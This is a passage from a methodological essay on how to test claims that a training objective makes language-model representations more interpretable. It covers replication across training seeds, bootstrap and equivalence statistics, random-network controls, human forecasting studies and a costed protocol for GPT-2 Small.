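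The rules are simple, and most use a single token or its immediate neighbours. For one weight in the quotation-mark circuit, the best rule based on the current token alone scored −0.98, because a quotation mark by itself doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. A rule that could use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83. Weights that depend on meaning or on a longer stretch of text would fail the test even if a person could explain them easily.

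Passing the test shows when a weight matters, but not what it computes. In Gao and colleagues' model, a neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, several of which have rules for numbers of a particular length. These rules identify the inputs on which each weight has an effect, but a reader would still have to work out how the neuron combines those effects and what later layers do with the result.

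## What evidence should a claim of more interpretable representations require?

A claim of greater interpretability is easier to test if researchers specify which kind they mean. The adversarially trained GPT-2 Small's activations were easier to reconstruct than the control's, but its circuit was smaller only at strict levels of faithfulness. The table gives the minimum evidence for five separate claims and a result that would count against each. All five assume that the team matched the training conditions as closely as the two objectives allow.

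| Claim | Minimum evidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| More decodable | Probes read a named property more accurately, or from fewer examples, at a layer chosen in advance. The team also reports selectivity and an untrained baseline. | The gap disappears on words whose label depends on context, or after the team tunes each model's probe separately. |
| More compact | Effective rank is lower at equal ability, with and without the first token and the few largest directions. | A few directions or tokens account for the gap, or the more compact model has lost information it needs. |
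| More decomposable | Features score higher at several sparsity levels, with several SAEs per model, and the lead is larger than in the random controls. | Models or SAEs with random weights show the same gap. |
| Simpler mechanism | Circuits for the same behaviour are smaller at every reasonable level of faithfulness, and they predict the effects of new interventions. | The order reverses at another level, or the smaller circuit fails on new inputs. |
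| Easier for people to predict | An explanation improves people's forecasts of the model's answers to new questions, and improves them more for one objective. | The improvement is the same for both objectives, or occurs only on easy questions. |

Compactness is the least useful of these claims on its own. Kulkarni and colleagues found that a model's loss on familiar text predicted its loss on unfamiliar text better than its effective rank did. How much a model forgot during fine-tuning was largely unrelated to its rank. A team that finds a lower rank has described the representations, but it needs one of the other four results to claim that they are more interpretable.

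Decomposability scores are noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. Two single scores had to be 0.016 apart on automated explanation, and 0.035 apart on sparse probing with one feature, for 95% confidence that the difference was not noise. One less common metric needed a gap of 0.083, although its average score was 0.094.

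Chanin then trained four similar SAE designs with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the designs that were clearly larger than chance, and four of those measure reconstruction, which doesn't require nameable features. On nine metrics, a different design scored best for each seed. Two language models will usually differ more than four variants of one SAE do, so the metrics may separate them better. But Chanin's minimum gaps account only for evaluation noise, not for variation between SAEs or language models.

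A team can also check whether it finds the same features or circuits each time. Barez and colleagues define stability across K seeds as the average similarity between every pair of results:

stability = 1/(K(K − 1)) · Σ Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ), over all pairs with i ≠ j

Fᵢ is the set of features or circuit components found with seed i, and Align is any measure of overlap. Repeating the method on one trained model measures the method's stability. To compare separately trained models, the team first has to match their components by what they do.

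### Why the training run is the unit of replication

An objective can produce many different models, and each training run yields one of them. To compare two objectives, a team therefore needs several runs of each. In this invented example, a probe for grammatical number scores as follows, in percentages:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
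| Objective A | 84.6 | 82.4 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 1.2 |
| Objective B | 85.3 | 86.6 | 83.6 | 84.2 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 1.2 |

With n runs per objective and a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval for the difference is

difference ± t · s√(2/n) = 1.1 ± 2.31 × 1.2 × √(2/5) = 1.1 ± 1.75

(2.31 is the value of t for ten runs in two groups.) The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.7 to 2.9 points, so the experiment hasn't shown which objective is better.

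Now suppose the team tests the probes on 100,000 tokens and treats each token as an independent observation. The standard error becomes

√(0.840 × 0.160 / 100,000 + 0.851 × 0.149 / 100,000) = 0.0016

or 0.16 points. The interval shrinks to between 0.8 and 1.4 points, and the gap is almost seven standard errors from zero. The calculation is wrong because the tokens all pass through the same few models. More tokens give a more precise accuracy for each of these models, but no information about what the next run would score.

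In simulations where runs varied a lot, Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, found that nominal 95% intervals that allowed only for the choice of test items contained the true difference about 53% of the time. Adding runs made the intervals narrower but didn't correct them. The problem also occurs in real experiments. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, found that results varied about twice as much between training runs as the usual sampling error would suggest.

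If the true difference were 1.1 points and the standard deviation were 1.2, a team would need about 20 runs per objective to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With five runs per objective, the team would have that chance only if the difference were at least 2.4 points.

### How much real training runs vary

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how GPT-style models vary between training runs. It extended the Pythia models to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, changing the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches. Training was mostly stable. Accuracy was similar across runs, and probes for seven linguistic properties, including parts of speech and sentiment, improved similarly during training.

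Models trained with different random seeds had similar accuracy but differed in their individual answers. On multiple-choice questions, their agreement settled at a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An explanation that predicts one model's answers may therefore do worse on another model trained the same way.

Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were also outliers, with spikes in training loss and poor final performance. If one run in five failed like this, a study that trained one model on each of two objectives would include at least one failed run 36% of the time. The other four sizes had no such outliers, so the real rate is uncertain. A team should decide in advance how to identify a failed run, preferably from its loss rather than its interpretability score, and report the results with and without it.

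Variation between seeds also depends heavily on the task. Knopov and Shvai analysed 25 BERT models that Google researchers had trained from different seeds and then fine-tuned. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 points on one test of whether one sentence follows from another, and 6.1 points on a smaller, less stable test of the same ability. A team therefore can't use the seed variation measured for one property or metric as an estimate for another.

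### Allowing for both runs and test items

Those 25 models come from *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), which also introduced a method called the Multi-Bootstrap. To compare two objectives, a researcher resamples the training runs with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all, and resamples the test items in the same way. The researcher then recalculates the difference in average scores and repeats the procedure perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results reflects the limited numbers of both runs and test items.

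Sellam and colleagues studied gender bias, measured as the correlation between a model's pronoun choices for 60 occupations and the real share of women in them. They compared training on text with swapped pronouns from the start with doing so only in a short final phase. Training from the start gave a correlation 0.064 lower. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. With 25 runs and only 60 occupations, the choice of occupations added more uncertainty than the choice of runs, so a team can't assume that variation between seeds is always the main problem.

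Pairing the runs can reduce the uncertainty. Sellam and colleagues gave each of their 25 original models the short final phase and compared every model with its own earlier version. The original correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, but most models improved, and the average fall across all the models was 0.162 (p = 0.001). The Multi-Bootstrap accounts for the pairing by drawing the same runs for both versions.

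Models trained from scratch on different objectives can be paired by giving them the same initial weights and data order, but this helps only if seeds that do well with one objective tend to do well with the other. With five pairs and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the confidence interval for the difference between objectives is ±1.5 points if the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5. If the scores are uncorrelated, it is ±2.1, which is wider than the ±1.75 without pairing because the variance must be estimated from only five differences.

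The Multi-Bootstrap also gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few runs. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations with two runs per method and large seed variation, its 95% intervals contained the true value 73–84% of the time. Coverage was usually close to 95% with five to eight runs. For small studies, it's safer to base the decision on one average score per run, as in the grammatical-number example, and use the bootstrap to show how much the choice of test items adds to the uncertainty.

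### What it takes to show that two objectives are equivalent

An interval from −0.7 to 2.9 fails to support a difference, but it doesn't show that there is none. To refute a claim, a team should choose the smallest difference that would matter and show that the interval lies inside it. Knopov and Shvai use a 90% interval, which is equivalent to testing separately, at the 5% level, that the difference is neither too high nor too low. If the true difference is zero, the approximate number of runs needed per objective is

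n = 2s²(1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

where δ is the largest difference that counts as negligible and the two constants give an 80% chance of success. With s = 1.2 and δ = 1 point, n is 25, or 26 after a correction for small samples. Halving δ would roughly quadruple the number.

The formula depends on a good estimate of s. Knopov and Shvai reanalysed an experiment with two runs per method and found that it had only about a 3% chance of demonstrating equivalence. Twelve runs per method would have given an 80% chance, but with so little data on s, the number needed could plausibly have been anywhere from four to thousands. They recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method, excluded from the final test. In their trials on a collection of 1,000 image models, tests planned directly from a five-run pilot succeeded 60–66% of the time instead of the intended 80%. Planning from a deliberately high estimate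 of the variance (the upper end of an 80% confidence bound) raised this to 78–80%.

### Choosing the layer and metric in advance

A team that compares five metrics at each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers makes 60 comparisons. Even if the objective has no effect, about three of them will be significant at the 5% level. The team can avoid this by choosing one metric and one layer, or an average over layers, before it trains the models for the final test. It can use pilot runs to make that choice if it excludes them from the final test.

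*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, is a good example of fixing the design in advance. Before any run started, a file recorded the task, the training budget, the two architectures and the rule for generating their 30 shared seeds. Nobody could then keep adding seeds until a result became significant, or drop seeds that weakened it.

If a team tests several claims, it can use the Holm correction. With five p-values, the smallest must be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on until one fails. For example, with p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.2, the first two pass. The third fails because 0.03 is above 0.05/3, so the remaining two fail automatically. This includes 0.04, which would have been significant on its own.

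The team can still explore every layer if it labels the results as exploratory. It can also search for the best layer and correct for the search by shuffling the objective labels among the runs many times, picking the best layer after each shuffle, and comparing the real best-layer result with those from the shuffles.

### Testing interpretability findings on random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same weakness and proposes applying each method to networks with random weights, where there is no learned mechanism to find. If B random networks produce scores, the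 p-value for the trained network is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

The paper tested probes on BERT this way with 100 random networks. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they weren't significantly better than probes on the random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better. The other layers may still hold part-of-speech information, because much of it is already in the word embeddings.

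As with Hewitt and Liang's ELMo baseline, the result depends on which weights are randomised. In a test on Pythia-160M, researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. Linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of named places with an R² of about 0.45 from the embeddings alone and about 0.38 after the random layers. Probes did better on the trained layers than on the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what its embeddings contained.

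When two objectives share an architecture, a comparison with random networks can't show which one produces more interpretable representations, but it can show whether a score reflects a property that neither model has learned. To test the difference between the objectives, the team can again shuffle the objective labels among the runs. There are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. With three runs per objective there are only 20 ways, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.1, however large the difference is.

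Random controls need replication too, because a single random choice can badly misrepresent the effect of random damage. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed randomly chosen attention heads as a control. In Pythia-1B, the original random choice gave a score of 36%, but eight other choices averaged 8%.

Passing these tests is only weak evidence for an explanation, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges, because several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well. In its example, a model copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one containing only B. A search for the smallest circuit would therefore miss one of the two components.

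A researcher can expose the error by setting B to 1 when X is 0. The full model then outputs 1, but the circuit containing only A predicts 0. This matters for comparing objectives because one objective might produce a model with more backup routes. That model's smallest circuit could look just as simple as the other's, but a person relying on it would mispredict the results of more interventions.

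### Testing whether people can predict the model

Experiments with people provide the most direct evidence for the last row of the table. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports one on nine image-recognition networks. For each unit (roughly, a neuron or a group of neurons that detects the same pattern), participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images would activate the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

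More than 1,900 people gave responses covering 767 units. With natural images as examples, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and few of the differences between networks were significant after a Holm correction. Newer and larger networks were no easier to predict than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014.

The easy version of the task exaggerated how well people understood the units, because the two new images were among the most extreme in the collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the examples were synthetic. The type of example also affected the comparison between networks. An adversarially trained network scored clearly higher than its ordinary counterpart with synthetic examples, though natural examples helped more with every network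 tested on both types.

Zimmermann and colleagues chose their sample size in a way worth copying. They decided that a difference of ten percentage points would matter, ran a pilot to see how much units varied, and calculated that they needed about 86 units per network. They used 84, with 30 people judging each. This took 63 participants per network, each answering 40 questions, plus practice questions and five obvious ones to catch inattentive people. But they tested only one trained network of each kind, so their error bars don't include variation between training runs. A comparison of objectives should spread its 84 units over several runs.

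A text version could show passages instead of images. The passages that don't activate the feature should match the topic of those that do, or participants could succeed by recognising the topic. This would test whether people understand individual features, not whether they can predict what the model will do.

A team could test whether an explanation, such as a circuit diagram, helps people predict a model's behaviour by showing it to one group and asking them how the model will answer new questions. A second group would make the same predictions without the explanation. About half the questions should be ones the model gets wrong, since participants could otherwise succeed by giving the right answer. Some should also be of a kind the team didn't use to find the circuit, because pruned circuits often fail on such questions.

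The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Forecasts without an explanation | Forecasts with an explanation | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72% correct | 78% correct | 6 points |
| Model B | 58% correct | 74% correct | 16 points |

A team that claims to have made a model's internal workings easier to understand should report how much its explanation improves predictions of the model's behaviour, as well as the final accuracy of those predictions. Suppose model A is easier to predict than model B, but mostly because its behaviour is easy to guess without looking inside the model. If the explanation of model B improves predictions more, it is the more useful explanation, even though final accuracy is higher for model A.

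Language models can also make the forecasts, which allows many more questions. The team should withhold which objective produced each model being compared, and should check a sample of the forecasts against people's. It should also use more than one language model to forecast, because scores can depend heavily on which one is used, as they did in the study of individual weights in sparse transformers.

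### A protocol for two GPT-2 Small objectives

Next-token and next-latent prediction are a good pair for a full test because both use causal attention and score every token, and the finished models have the same architecture. Twenty billion tokens per run is a reasonable amount of training, since probe scores in the PolyPythias models had mostly levelled off by then. A separate check is needed that the models can perform the behaviour under study, because Elimadi's ordinary GPT-2 could hardly do the Mary-and-John task after 9.9 billion tokens. Subject-verb agreement is probably a safer choice.

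1. Tune the learning rate with three runs per objective (6 runs).
2. Train five pilot seeds per objective (10 runs). Use them to choose the layer, check that the models can do the task, and estimate how much each metric varies.
3. Publish a plan that names one main metric for each claim, the smallest difference that matters, and the rule for identifying failed runs.
4. Train ten new seeds per objective on the same data (20 runs), and save checkpoints so that the models can also be compared at equal accuracy.
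5. Fit the probes and measure effective rank on every model. Compare the probe scores with those from 100 networks with random weights.
6. Train three SAEs on each of the 20 final models, plus one with a fixed random decoder and one on a re-randomised copy of the model, which makes 100 SAEs.
7. Extract circuits from several samples of prompts, and test them with new interventions and new kinds of sentence.
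8. Run the forecasting experiment with about 84 units or circuits per objective, spread evenly over the ten seeds.
9. Reduce each claim to one score per training run, calculate the interval for the difference, and apply the Holm correction to the five claims. Report all five results, including those that favour the control.

The total is 36 training runs. If the pilot gives a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the cautious estimate that Knopov and Shvai recommend is 1.6. Ten runs per objective would then give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.1 points, or 2.6 if the result must pass the strictest Holm threshold.

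### The objection that this costs too much

Few academic groups can train 36 language models for one comparison. Each MultiBERTs model took about 1,728 hours of TPU time, so 36 like them would take over 62,000 hours. GPT-2 Small takes less time on modern hardware. At the speed of Vicentino's next-token run on one H100, 36 runs of 20 billion tokens would take about 4,000 GPU hours, or three weeks on eight H100s. This estimate excludes the work on SAEs and circuits, and the payments to participants. Zimmermann and colleagues paid $2.79 per participant, but their participants looked at pictures, and reading passages takes longer.

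The number of runs a comparison needs depends on the size of the effect. Van der Wal and colleagues found training to be largely stable, which could support a stronger objection that most runs are unnecessary. If two objectives differ by ten points and seeds by one, a few runs are enough to show the difference. But many reported differences between objectives are only a point or two, and a team can't know how much its own metric varies until it has trained several seeds.

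A design that needs less compute starts from existing models. PolyPythias includes ten runs at 160 million parameters, with the same width as GPT-2 Small. A team could train two copies of each model for another billion tokens, one on next-token prediction and the other on the new objective. The 20 short runs would use 20 billion tokens in total, as many as one run in the full protocol, and each starting model would act as its own control. The team could then check the result on a second family of models, an earlier release from the Mistral project with ten GPT-2 runs at 124 and 355 million parameters.

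This design supports a weaker claim, such as "further training with this objective made grammatical number easier to decode than the same amount of further next-token training". Like Elimadi's experiment, it doesn't show what training with the objective from random weights would produce. If the team also leaves out the forecasting experiment, it can't claim that people find the models easier to predict.

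Using smaller models also saves money. In PolyPythias, probe scores followed almost identical paths during training across model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99. Small models are therefore useful for pilots, but these were all next-token models, so the correlation doesn't show that an objective that scores higher than another in small models would also do so in larger ones.

The option that takes the least compute is to train one model on the new objective and compare it with ten existing control runs. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the new model would have to differ from the control average by about 2.8 points to fall outside the range expected of another control run. The team could then say that this model is unusual, but not that its objective reliably produces models like it.
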